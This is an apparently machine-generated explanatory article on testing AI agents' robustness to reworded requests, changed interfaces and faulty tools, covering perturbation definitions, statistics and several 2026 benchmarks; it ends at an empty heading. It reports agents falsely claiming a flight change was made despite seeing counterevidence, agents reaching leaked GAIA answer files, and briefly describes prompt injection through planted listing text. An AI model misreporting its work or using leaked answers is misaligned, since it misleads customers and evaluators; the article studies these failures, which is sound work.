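# How small environment changes and faulty tools affect the success of AI agents

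## What it means for an agent to be sensitive to a harmless change

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it finishes or the run stops. Agents answer customer-service requests, edit code, fill in web forms and book travel. They work through text and software interfaces, which constantly change in ways a human clerk would hardly notice. For example, a customer may word a request differently, an airline may move a button, or a server may answer late. After such a change, agents sometimes fail on a task they had previously completed. Measuring this weakness requires a definition of a harmless change and careful arithmetic.

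Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday morning. The agent asks for the reservation number, looks up the booking, checks the airline's rules, searches Saturday's flights, proposes one and, once the customer agrees, changes the reservation. Each request the agent makes to the airline's systems is a tool call, which names a tool, supplies the details it needs and returns a result or an error. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of what it read and did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of this kind with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, thirteen tools and a second language model playing the customer. At the end, a program compares the airline's database with the one correct final state, so an agent fails if it says it has rebooked the flight but hasn't changed the reservation.

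A language model alone only produces text. The harness is the software that gives it instructions, runs its tool calls, handles errors and decides when to stop. Some authors call it a "scaffold", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that neither word has a settled definition. The harness alone can change the outcome. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) kept the model constant across 35 releases of a harness to isolate the harness's effect on a coding agent's quality. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and harness together. A fair test of harmless changes therefore keeps both the model and the harness fixed.

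### When a change counts as harmless

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the instruction, the environment or the tools that keeps the goal the same and leaves at least one valid solution. The run without the change is called the clean run. Software engineers had related ideas earlier, including metamorphic relations (rules for how a known change to the input should affect the output) and fault injection (introducing controlled errors into a running system).

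*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to check both conditions in every altered task, and rejects any task that no longer has its original goal or can no longer be solved. It adds automatic checks where the benchmark offers them. But a model's judgment that a task can be solved is weaker evidence than a working solution, and Anthropic recommends that each task have a reference solution shown to pass the grader.

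The definition is harder to apply when a change removes information. Suppose a tester rewrites the customer's request as "I need to fly Saturday instead of Friday", leaving out that the customer wants a morning flight. The sentence is natural, but the agent can learn the preference only by asking, so the second condition holds only if someone is there to answer. Xu and colleagues allow such omissions and change the grading so that the agent must request the missing detail before a simulated user supplies it. In one of their tasks, about a corporate acquisition, the edit removes a figure that the calculation needs. The correct answer is still 5,871.6 million dollars, but the agent has to ask for the figure to reach it. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) starts its airline tasks with messages as brief as "I need to cancel a booking" and leaves the agent to ask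 for the rest.

If the agent has no user to ask, dropping a detail from the request breaks the task. An agent that books Saturday evening has done what the message asked, but the grader marks it wrong for not matching the missing detail. Anthropic describes this flaw in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests assumed a particular one. Even when a user is available, dropping a detail mostly tests whether the agent asks questions. Averaging those results with results from paraphrases that keep every detail mixes this skill with the ability to handle rewording.

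A redesign that adds a step is easier to count as harmless. If the airline inserts a confirmation page between choosing a flight and changing the reservation, the goal is the same and the task can still be solved, as long as the step limit leaves room for it. The airline runs in *Communication Policy Evolution* end after 100 turns, so an agent that needed 99 on the clean task could fail a redesign that adds two clicks without being confused by it. The new version is also slightly harder, and some testers exclude such changes. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), which only renames tools, reviewers checked that each new name made the action neither easier nor harder. Other testers keep these changes and report the added effort separately. *StressWeb* (2026) does this for web agents, with one figure for retained success and another for extra steps. The two figures don't always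 move together, because some agents in that test committed early to a wrong action and stopped after fewer steps than on the clean site.

If the tool that changes reservations returns an error on every call and there is no other way to make the change, the goal is the same but the task has no solution, so this is not a perturbation. Every agent scores zero, and the drop is caused by the airline's systems. One could still test whether the agent reports the failure honestly or hands the customer to a human, but that is a new task and needs its own grader. If the tool fails once and then recovers, the change counts as a perturbation, since the agent can solve the task by retrying.

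It is less clear whether a valid solution remains when the agent has to work around the broken tool. If the airline's rules permit it, the agent might cancel the old reservation and book a new one, but a grader that checks for the old reservation with a new flight in it would reject the result. So "a valid solution" has to mean one that the grader accepts, and a tester who breaks a tool has to check the grader as well as the remaining tools.

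### Variation without any change, and variation on purpose

An agent can also fail a task that it solved earlier, even when nothing has changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separately scores consistency, which is steadiness under identical conditions, and robustness, which is steadiness under altered conditions. The paper reports variation between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, and lists rounding differences and server load among the causes.

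Whether variation in an agent's results counts as sensitivity or chance depends on what the tester holds fixed. Yao and colleagues measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of all sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. The simulated customer in their test may word the request differently on each attempt, so pass^k reflects some sensitivity to wording as well as chance.

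An agent's results can vary between identical runs, so a change to its environment has a detectable effect only if it alters the results by more than that variation. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias. The study tested single answers, with no tools or multi-step tasks, but the same reasoning applies to agents. The effect of a redesigned booking page, for example, needs to be compared with the variation from a second run on the original page or with the effect of an edit that should not matter. If the change being studied is itself a paraphrase, only the second unchanged run is a suitable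 comparison.

Deliberate attacks differ from the changes in a perturbation test because an attacker picks whatever works best. For example, an attacker might plant text in a flight listing that instructs the agent to send the customer's details elsewhere, which security researchers call prompt injection. Testing against attacks therefore describes a worst case, whereas a perturbation test samples changes that an agent would meet anyway and estimates an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study for this reason, and the results of one kind of test do not predict those of the other. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two kinds of test. It attaches misleading descriptions to tools, as an attacker might, but prepares them in advance and tests every model on the same set.

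### Where a change can enter

Researchers often describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. At every moment the world is in some state, and an action moves it to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives only observations that reveal part of the state. For the rebooking agent, the hidden state includes the airline's database and what the customer actually wants. Zhou and colleagues also include how each tool actually works and the current health of each service. A reward, here success or failure, scores the outcome.

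Each part of this picture is a place where a test can differ from the clean run.

| Where the change enters | Example for the rebooking agent | Part of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer asks for the same Saturday morning flight in other words | The agent's evidence about the hidden goal |
| Observation | Search results list the price before the departure time, or write dates differently | How the state appears to the agent |
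| Set of available tools | A second tool has nearly the same name as the right one | The actions on offer |
| Result of a tool call | The first request to change the reservation times out | How the world responds to an action |

Studies group these changes differently, so an "observation" score in one paper may cover changes that another paper counts elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues classify a typo in the customer's request as an "observation" change and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed as a "reward" change. Xu and colleagues have separate categories for what the user says, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier interaction, and the description of the tools and what they return.

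The hidden state can also make a small disturbance hard to handle. After a timeout, the reservation may or may not have changed, and the agent sees the same error message either way. An agent that assumes the request failed and retries it can book the customer twice, so a careful agent looks up the booking again first.

### Measuring the loss

Let *C* be the agent's success rate on clean runs and *P* its success rate on the same *N* tasks under perturbation. Let *L* be the number of tasks lost (solved clean, failed when perturbed) and *G* the number gained, the reverse. Four measures are in common use:

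- absolute drop = C − P, in percentage points, which equals 100 × (L − G) / N
- relative degradation = 100 × (C − P) / C, the share of the clean score that disappears
- robustness ratio = P / C, often capped as min(P / C, 1)
- flip rate = 100 × (L + G) / N, the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction

Suppose the rebooking agent solves 60 of 100 tasks on the familiar site. After a redesign, it fails 18 of those but solves 8 that it had failed before, so it now solves 50. The absolute drop is 10 points, the relative degradation is 16.7% and the robustness ratio is 0.83. The flip rate is 26% because it counts every task whose outcome changed, while the absolute drop subtracts the gains from the losses.

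Is the drop real? The 74 tasks with unchanged outcomes carry no information about direction, so the question concerns the 26 that flipped. If the redesign did nothing, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, measures how far the split departs from even:

(L − G)² / (L + G) = (18 − 8)² / 26 = 3.85

The result barely passes the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. With 17 losses and 9 gains, the test statistic would have been only 2.46. Pairing still helps a great deal, since comparing 60 out of 100 with 50 out of 100 as if they came from different sets of tasks would give a *p*-value of about 0.16.

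Whether an 18-to-8 split is even barely significant depends on the version of the McNemar test. The exact version gives 7.6%, the probability that 26 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. The mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 5.2%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) and preferred the mid-*p* and ordinary tests to the exact one, which they consider too conservative. Small counts of flips are normal in this field. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), which rewords requests to email agents, the median comparison on one question set had 18 flipped items, and 20 of its 114 comparisons had fewer than ten.

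Borderline results are even less reliable when a study runs many tests. If a study independently tests twelve kinds of perturbation and none has any effect, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is about 46%. In *After the Fix* (2026), a study of whether agents benefit from corrected past experience, one comparison had a *p*-value of 0.025 after adjustment for the tests in its own group, but 0.075 after adjustment for all 24 tests.

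The flip rate and McNemar's test measure different things, so neither replaces the other. A flip rate of 26% may occur even when a change has no effect. If 52 of the 100 tasks are coin tosses for this agent and the other 48 always come out the same way, two clean runs would disagree on about 26 tasks. McNemar's test accounts for this noise because it needs only the direction of the flips. However, *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of clinical agents, points out that a change can reliably help on some cases and hurt on others, so that the effects cancel out and McNemar's test misses the change almost entirely. Detecting such a change requires comparing its flip rate with the flip rate between clean runs.

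Absolute and relative drops can also rank models in opposite orders. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across everyday software, Xu and colleagues report that the model Kimi-K3 fell from 32.0 to 23.0 and Qwen3.8-Max from 12.0 to 7.1. Kimi-K3 lost more points (9.0 against 4.9), but Qwen3.8-Max lost a larger share of its clean score (40.8% against 28.1%). Xu and colleagues prefer the relative figure because a model with a low clean score has little to lose and would otherwise look robust. That is a fair reason, but when the clean score is low, a single run can change the relative figure a lot. Qwen3.8-Max's 12.0 represents three successes on 25 clean tasks, each run once. With two successes, its relative degradation would have been about 11%; with four, about 56%. Publishing *C* and *P* next to either measure lets readers see how much the result depends on a few runs.

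Capping the robustness ratio at 1 can make an agent look sensitive to a change that has no effect on it. Rabanser and colleagues use min(P / C, 1) for tool faults, altered environments and reworded prompts, where *P* is the success rate with the change and *C* the rate without it. The cap avoids rewarding an agent for doing better when its tools break, but it also biases the ratio downward. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, with or without the change. Chance will put *P* above *C* about as often as below it. The cap reduces the lucky results to 1 and leaves the unlucky ones unchanged, so the ratio averages about 0.96. Averaging several capped ratios into one robustness score does not remove the bias, because they are all too low on average. More runs per task shrink it, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, but if neither of two agents is affected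 by a change, the one with noisier results still tends to get the lower score. An uncapped ratio, reported with its uncertainty, avoids the problem.

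## How perturbation tests are built

All of these measures compare runs that should differ in only one respect. A tester has to choose a change, make it without altering anything else, and then judge whether the outcome is correct. Testers mostly use metamorphic testing, edits to existing benchmark tasks, or faults injected into the agent's tools, and some studies combine these methods.

### Metamorphic testing

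Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. Often no oracle exists, or writing out the correct answer for every input takes too much work. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, checks a relation between two outputs instead. The tester takes a source input, such as a customer's request, and applies a fixed transformation to get a follow-up input, such as the same request in other words. The tester then runs the program on both inputs and records a failure if the outputs do not have the expected relation. For a reworded request, the outputs are usually expected to match. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the method is appealing because testers can use one relation to check millions of automatically generated pairs without labelled answers.

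*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares the final state of the environment across runs rather than the agent's text, because two correct runs may word their replies differently and call tools in a different order. Each relation pairs a function φ, which rewrites the task description, with a function ψ, which gives the expected effect on the final state. Most rewordings should not change that state, so if the original task leaves a confirmed Saturday booking in the database, the reworded version must too. The relations cover synonyms, paraphrases, switches between active and passive voice, reordered constraints, split or merged instructions, irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and different ways of giving a date.

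A relation between two runs cannot show which one is wrong, and it cannot detect a mistake that both share. For example, an agent that wrongly books Sunday in response to both wordings still satisfies the relation. If a benchmark already has a grader, as Gupta's does, the tester can score each run separately and use the relations only to generate variants.

### Editing existing benchmark tasks

A suite built on an existing benchmark keeps that benchmark's tasks and grader. Xu and colleagues edit one of the four inputs named earlier, from the user's message to the tool descriptions. They remove something, add something irrelevant or replace something with an error, which gives twelve kinds of perturbation. A language model reads the clean task, picks a kind that fits it and writes the edit, using examples as a guide. For instance, it may insert a hyphen into a tool's advertised name without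 changing the software behind it. If the edit removes information, the grader changes too, as described earlier. A second model checks each edit, and failed edits go back for another attempt. With 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, each tested model gets 300 altered runs per benchmark.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which tests agents that work in the command line, requires more evidence that a task remains solvable. A model alters the environment and writes an adapted solution, which must pass the unchanged grader. A separate solver, starting fresh, must also succeed at least once in several attempts. The original solution must fail. This last rule keeps only changes that break a known solution, so the results describe adaptation to disruptive changes and probably overstate the effect of an average change.

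### Fault injection

Real servers fail too rarely and unpredictably for testers to wait for them, so testers cause failures deliberately. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) traces this method from hardware tests to chaos engineering, in which engineers cause controlled failures in live systems to see whether the systems keep working. To test an agent, the tester places software between the agent and its tools that forwards each tool call, blocks it or alters the result. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses this method with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and other testers apply it to messages between agents.

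Random failures make two runs hard to compare, because the agent may receive different data in each. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, address this by recording and replaying:

1. In the clean run the agent uses its real tools, and the software stores each response under the tool's name, the details supplied and the number of the call.
2. In the faulted run the agent gets the stored responses back, except for one that the tester has chosen to alter. If the agent then takes a new path and makes a call with no stored response, the call goes to the real tool.
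3. In an optional third run the tester adds a fix, such as an automatic retry, and repeats exactly the same fault to see whether the failure disappears.

The live calls in the second step can change data that later runs use. A clean run of the rebooking task moves the reservation, so a later live lookup would find the customer already booked on Saturday. Mazumder and Lia intend live comparisons for read-only or isolated servers, and an isolated server that accepts changes also needs a reset before each run.

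Mazumder and Lia's suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults, grouped into failed calls, defective data and hostile content. The five agent configurations passed between 77 (Llama) and 105 (DeepSeek) scenarios. All five did worst on defective data, where even DeepSeek passed only 29 of 40. An automatic retry raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every fix. Mazumder and Lia wrote the defective-data scenarios themselves and ask readers to treat the finding about that group as a hypothesis.

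An agent can pass a test in this suite without finishing its task. After a timeout, for example, it passes if it acknowledges the problem and invents no result. The scores therefore measure honest fault handling and are not comparable with a success rate under perturbation. Mazumder and Lia reran 36 scenarios, got identical verdicts, and concluded that any difference between runs comes from the fault. But seeing no changes in 36 reruns is still compatible with verdicts changing up to about 8% of the time.

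### ReliabilityBench and its reliability surface

Gupta combines repeated runs, reworded tasks and injected faults in one quantity, the reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of pass^k, with task changes of intensity ε and tool faults of intensity λ

R(1, 0, 0) is an ordinary benchmark score. R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance of two successes in two attempts with moderately altered requests and moderately unreliable tools. λ corresponds to a failure rate per tool call, but ε is the sum of weights that the tester assigns to the relations in use, so it has no natural unit. Paraphrasing enters at ε = 0.3 in Gupta's definition but at 0.2 in the experiment. Readers therefore need the list of edits to interpret a score at ε = 0.2.

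The fault injector follows a short procedure each time the agent calls a tool:

1. It draws a random number and uses it to select a fault type or none. At λ = 0.2, faults strike 17.5% of calls. Timeouts and temporary rate limits (refusals after too many requests) each make up a quarter of them, and truncated responses, changed data formats and stale data make up the rest.
2. With no fault, the tool runs and the agent gets the true result.
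3. If a retry could clear the fault, the agent gets an error message and the tool does not run.
4. For any other fault, the tool runs and the agent gets an altered result.

Under the third rule, a timeout always means nothing happened, so the agent can retry safely. Gupta's agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts alone, but they never faced the harder case described earlier, in which a timed-out change may already have gone through.

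The experiment was small, with 20 tasks (five each from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping) and two attempts at each task under every condition. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are several generations older than the models Xu and colleagues used. Each model ran in two harnesses: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures. Including a separate comparison of fault types, there were 1,280 runs.

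Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs on the original requests (155 of 160) and 88.1% at ε = 0.2 (141 of 160). The 160 runs cover the same 20 tasks eight times each, so they provide less information than 160 separate tasks would. Gupta labels the 96.9% as single-run success in one place and as success in both attempts in another. Only the first label fits, because 160 runs make 80 pairs and no whole number of pairs out of 80 gives 96.9%.

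The finer comparisons depend on very few runs. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage because agents passed 75 of 80 runs (93.75%) with rate limits alone and 77 of 80 (96.25%) with mixed faults. The claim that ReAct recovers from faults better than Reflexion is based on 38 recoveries from 47 faults for ReAct and 35 from 52 for Reflexion. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

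### What makes a test valid

A drop in success is evidence about the agent only if the altered task is still the same task. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) express this requirement as a contract that a program can check before any agent runs. For an invoice payment, the contract fixes the payee, amount and currency, lists the fields a tester may edit, and names the acceptable ways to pay. An altered task is valid if it is well formed, the edit is permitted, the protected facts are unchanged and at least one accepted way to complete it still works.

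Some testers save effort by accepting any edit that leaves the text numerically similar to the original. When Shahriyar and colleagues tried this with four similarity models, it accepted 75–100% of edits that changed the task, such as replacing the payee, and rejected 24–45% of valid tests that only added a hostile note. Replacing a name changes the similarity score less than adding a sentence does, but only the new name changes who should get the money.

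Testers can also easily misjudge whether an altered task is still solvable. Among 96 altered cases, a saved solution failed on 32 that another approved route could still complete, and it succeeded on 16 in which the task itself had changed. Replaying the saved steps successfully therefore shows that the original outcome is still reachable, but a failed replay shows only that those steps no longer work. In *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which alters websites, reviewers confirm by hand that every condition has a working solution and that the grader rejects near misses, such as an unsaved edit.

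The agent also has to encounter the fault. At Gupta's rate of 17.5% per call, a run with five tool calls has a 38% chance of encountering no fault, which dilutes any measured effect. Discarding those runs may bias the results, because an agent that makes fewer calls is more likely to avoid the fault. *When Tools Fail* (2026) avoids this problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. Whichever tool the agent tries first fails and the others keep working, so the agent encounters the fault but can still finish the task.

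Realism is the condition with the least evidence behind it. Gupta gives a plausible origin for each fault, such as a load balancer for a dropped connection, but no measured frequencies to justify the mix or rates of faults. The tests therefore show how much an agent's success drops when these faults occur, but not how much it would drop in deployment. To estimate that, a tester would have to draw faults from a working system's logs, in the proportions found there.

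### What the agent could have known

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fault test must record when the agent could have noticed the error. In its example, an airline's tool reports that it has changed a customer's flight but leaves the reservation as it was. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the change is done, then looks up the reservation and finds the old flight. In another, it looks up the reservation first and sees the old flight, but still tells the customer that the change is done. The fault and the false claim are the same in both runs, but only the second agent ignored evidence it already had.

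They count counterevidence as valid only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty result, concerns the same item in the same state, is unaffected by the fault, and is enough to contradict the error given what the agent already knows. They include a fault only if some permitted sequence of tool calls would reveal such evidence before the agent first uses the affected fact. They then classify each run by whether the evidence arrived before that first use, after it, or never.

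He and colleagues built 120 cases on the airline and retail tasks of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, 30 for each of four faults. Two of the faults produce a response that contradicts itself: an airline booking whose return date is too early for its outbound flight, and a payment method that no longer matches its identifier. The third swaps an option on an ordered item, which the agent can detect by checking the product record. The fourth is the change that never happens. Each of five model configurations was tested with faults only on tasks it had first solved without them. Of 1,191 runs set up with a fault, 1,189 triggered it. People reviewed 120 runs, and in 111 of them the automatic label matched the final human verdict on whether the agent relied on the fault.

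The main analysis takes one run per case and configuration. In all 149 runs with the wrong return date, the agents relied on that date even though the contradicting evidence was in view. In the runs with the unperformed change, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141. They had seen counterevidence before using the report in 17 of those 101 runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

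The timing of counterevidence affects what a failure rate measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra both relied on the false report in every run, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw counterevidence in its 30 runs, and GPT-5.6-Terra saw it in time in only 2 of 25. Their 100% rates mostly reflect a failure to check the reservation and provide little or no evidence about how either model treats a contradiction it has seen. Failing to check is still a weakness, but an instruction to look up the record after each change might fix it. That instruction would not help an agent that disregards what it reads.

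The interface also affected the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which counterevidence arrived in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. They recommend publishing the number of runs with timely evidence alongside any reliance rate. Automated analysis cannot yet produce that number unaided, because the best method they tried found the exact step where the agent first relied on the report in only 51% of cases. They also caution that comparisons between the timing classes are descriptive, since the agent's own choices determine which class a run falls into.

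### One rebooking task as four tests

Suppose a customer writes "Please move reservation 4471 from Friday to Saturday morning", and the database contains exactly one suitable Saturday flight. A tester can build these four runs from this request.

| Run | What the tester changes | The agent passes if | What the tester checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | Reservation 4471 holds the Saturday morning flight and no other booking has changed | A reference solution passes the grader |
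| Paraphrase | "I can't fly on Friday any more. Could reservation 4471 go on a morning flight the day after?" | The final database state matches the correct clean state | The number, the day and the time of day are all still there |
| Renamed field | Flight search returns "departs_at" instead of "departure_time", with the same values | The final database state matches the correct clean state | The reference solution calls the search, and the new name still distinguishes departure from arrival |
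| Timeout | The first request to change the reservation times out, and later requests work | The final state is correct, with one change and one charge | The reservation lookup works, so the agent can find out what happened |

A field called just "time" would fail the check in the third row because nobody could tell whether it meant departure or arrival. The timeout needs two versions with the same pass condition. In one, the request never reaches the airline. In the other, the airline makes the change but the reply gets lost.

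After the runs, the tester should check the log to confirm that the agent received the renamed field or the timeout. The tester should also repeat the clean run as often as the perturbed runs and keep all tasks in the comparison, including those that the agent fails in the clean run. If the comparison includes only tasks with a successful clean run, the clean score is 100% by construction, and chance can only lower the perturbed scores. He et al. selected tasks this way, but they were studying reliance on faults, not a drop in success.

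### How many tasks a five-point drop requires

The number depends mainly on the flip rate, because only flipped tasks count in McNemar's test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest difference a paired comparison can detect. Rearranged for the number of tasks, it is

n ≈ 7.85 × f / d²

where f is the share of tasks that flip and d is the true drop, both as fractions. The constant assumes a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. For a five-point drop, a flip rate of 10% requires about 314 tasks and 20% requires about 628. The redesigned booking page in the earlier example, with its flip rate of 26%, would need about 817.

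If the change only causes losses, fewer tasks are enough. In that case, *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that detecting a five-point change with 80% power takes 157 tasks. The exact version of the test still needs six flips in the same direction, so *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) puts the smallest detectable gap at 6/n. Xu and colleagues ran 25 tasks per benchmark, which makes the smallest detectable gap 24 points for a single kind of perturbation. Pooling their twelve kinds gives 300 altered runs, but all of them share the same 25 clean runs.

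Measured flip rates for coding agents lead to similar task counts. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses and could detect a difference of 5.2 points with 80% power using 447 tasks, but no difference of any size with that power using 45. Testing twelve kinds of perturbation separately requires more tasks. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by twelve, a flip rate of 20% calls for about 1,100 tasks instead of 628.

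Repeating the same tasks can help detect small differences in agents' scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that nine runs per agent can detect a two-point difference if the overall score typically varies by 1.5 points between runs. By the same arithmetic, two runs can detect a five-point difference. A 25-task benchmark cannot be that steady, because one task changing between pass and fail moves its score by four points. More runs also make the result more precise only for the tasks tested. They can show that an agent does worse on these 25 tasks after a redesign, but not that it would do worse on the requests that other customers send.

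## Reworded and reformatted instructions

Two requests are semantically equivalent if the same outcomes satisfy both. An agent that reliably succeeds on only one of them has reacted to the wording. Rewording a request can easily change the task by accident.

### Where equivalence breaks down

Whether two requests are equivalent depends on the options available to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline customer who "would like to depart after 11 AM" and a casual rewording that asks for "nothing before 11 AM please". A noon flight with free seats satisfies both requests. If only a 10:30 flight has seats, the first wording might allow it but the second would not, because the rewording has turned a preference into a rule. The same rewording turns a refusal of travel insurance into a refusal of "any add-ons like insurance", which might also rule out a seat upgrade. A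 tester therefore has to check both requests against the database the agent will use.

The order of words can also matter. A customer can give independent details, such as the date and the number of bags, in any order. But "the cheapest flight, if it leaves after 11" and "the cheapest flight that leaves after 11" are different requests. If the day's cheapest flight leaves at 9, only the second request leads to a booking. Translation can also introduce errors. "Half nine" means 9:30 in British English, but the German "halb neun" means 8:30. Rabanser and colleagues list translations among the rewordings that an agent should withstand, although their experiment does not include any.

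Leaving out a detail most clearly changes what an instruction means, so Xu and colleagues expect the agent to ask for the missing detail. A request that identifies its target by position, such as "the third flight on the list", no longer means the same as a description of that flight once the list is reordered.

In an early measurement, *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reported losses of 13–19% when they rephrased the requests and much smaller losses when they added related tools to the toolkit. Their test scored whether a model produced the right tool call, so it could not show whether an agent would have recovered later in a longer task.

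### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents on whole tasks. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. GAIA's grader compares a short final answer with the correct one. The second was the airline tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so the study kept only the 26 verified ones. The researchers used one harness per benchmark and ran every task five times unchanged, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

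They then made three kinds of change:

- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request. The main results use versions that imitate hurried typing, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". On τ-bench, the simulated customer keeps up the style in later messages.
- **Names and formats.** On τ-bench, a tool might return "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", or "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". On GAIA, this test also edits the question itself, for example by putting it in lower case and rewriting a date, so the score partly measures rewording.
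- **Tool faults.** The harness triggered a fault with probability 0.2 on each call. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and dropped connections made up 90% of the faults.

The current scores are on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard that reflects the final published version of the study, which adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The scores below combine both benchmarks and use the capped robustness ratio, so 0.87 means an agent kept 87% of its clean success rate.

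| Change | Lowest of 15 agents | Median | Highest | Agents at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Names and formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 2 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents score near the maximum on faults and format changes, while sensitivity to paraphrase varies widely between models. In these combined scores, however, the range is about as wide for faults as for paraphrases. The clearer difference is that almost every agent did worse when instructions were paraphrased. High accuracy did not prevent this. The most accurate agent, at 80.0% on clean runs, scored 0.90 on paraphrases, while the agent with the best paraphrase score was only 50.3% accurate on clean runs.

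Few faults reached the agents, which weakens the evidence from the near-perfect fault scores. In the published pseudocode, the harness makes up to three attempts to recover from a fault, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail for 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent sees an error on about 2.1% of its calls and has a 19% chance of seeing any error in a ten-call task. By contrast, every task in the paraphrase test has a reworded request. The study can therefore show that agents cope with rare errors, most of which a retry would clear, but not that they cope better with broken tools than with new wording.

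Robustness is one of four dimensions in the study, along with consistency, safety and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents average between 0.55 and 0.87. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only slightly.

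### Why τ-bench suffers less than GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when instructions were paraphrased, while several lost a lot on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench accepts only a narrow set of tool calls, so an agent that slightly misreads an instruction still tends to take the right action. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may start a different web search and build on the mistake at every later step.

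Two other Princeton dashboard pages allow a rough check of this explanation. *Robustness on GAIA* covers 12 agents, and *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers 13. Neither page states its version, but their shorter lists of agents suggest that both predate the final version. The average paraphrase score is 0.81 on GAIA and 0.91 on τ-bench, which fits the explanation.

However, the gap comes mainly from the less accurate agents. The six most accurate agents on GAIA average 0.90, close to the 0.93 of the six most accurate on τ-bench. The other six on GAIA average 0.72, against 0.90 for the other seven on τ-bench. If a narrow choice of actions explains the gap, it mostly helps the less accurate agents.

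The explanation also predicts larger losses on harder GAIA questions, because they require longer searches, in which an early mistake can do more damage. Rabanser and colleagues report no systematic relationship between robustness and difficulty, although they note in one caption that paraphrase scores are an exception. The prediction therefore has no clear support yet.

Other differences between the benchmarks could produce the same gap. On τ-bench, the agent can catch a misreading by asking the customer a question or confirming a booking before making it, while on GAIA it has nobody to ask. GAIA also requires a nearly exact answer, so if paraphrased instructions loosen the requested answer format, the agent can fail even when it finds the right information.

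Leaked answers also make the GAIA figures harder to interpret. Before the final version, Princeton found that agents could reach an answer file and that some went directly to online copies of the benchmark. An agent that searches for a question's exact words is less likely to find such a copy if the question has been reworded. Part of the drop under paraphrasing could therefore come from agents losing access to the answers.

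### AgentNoiseBench

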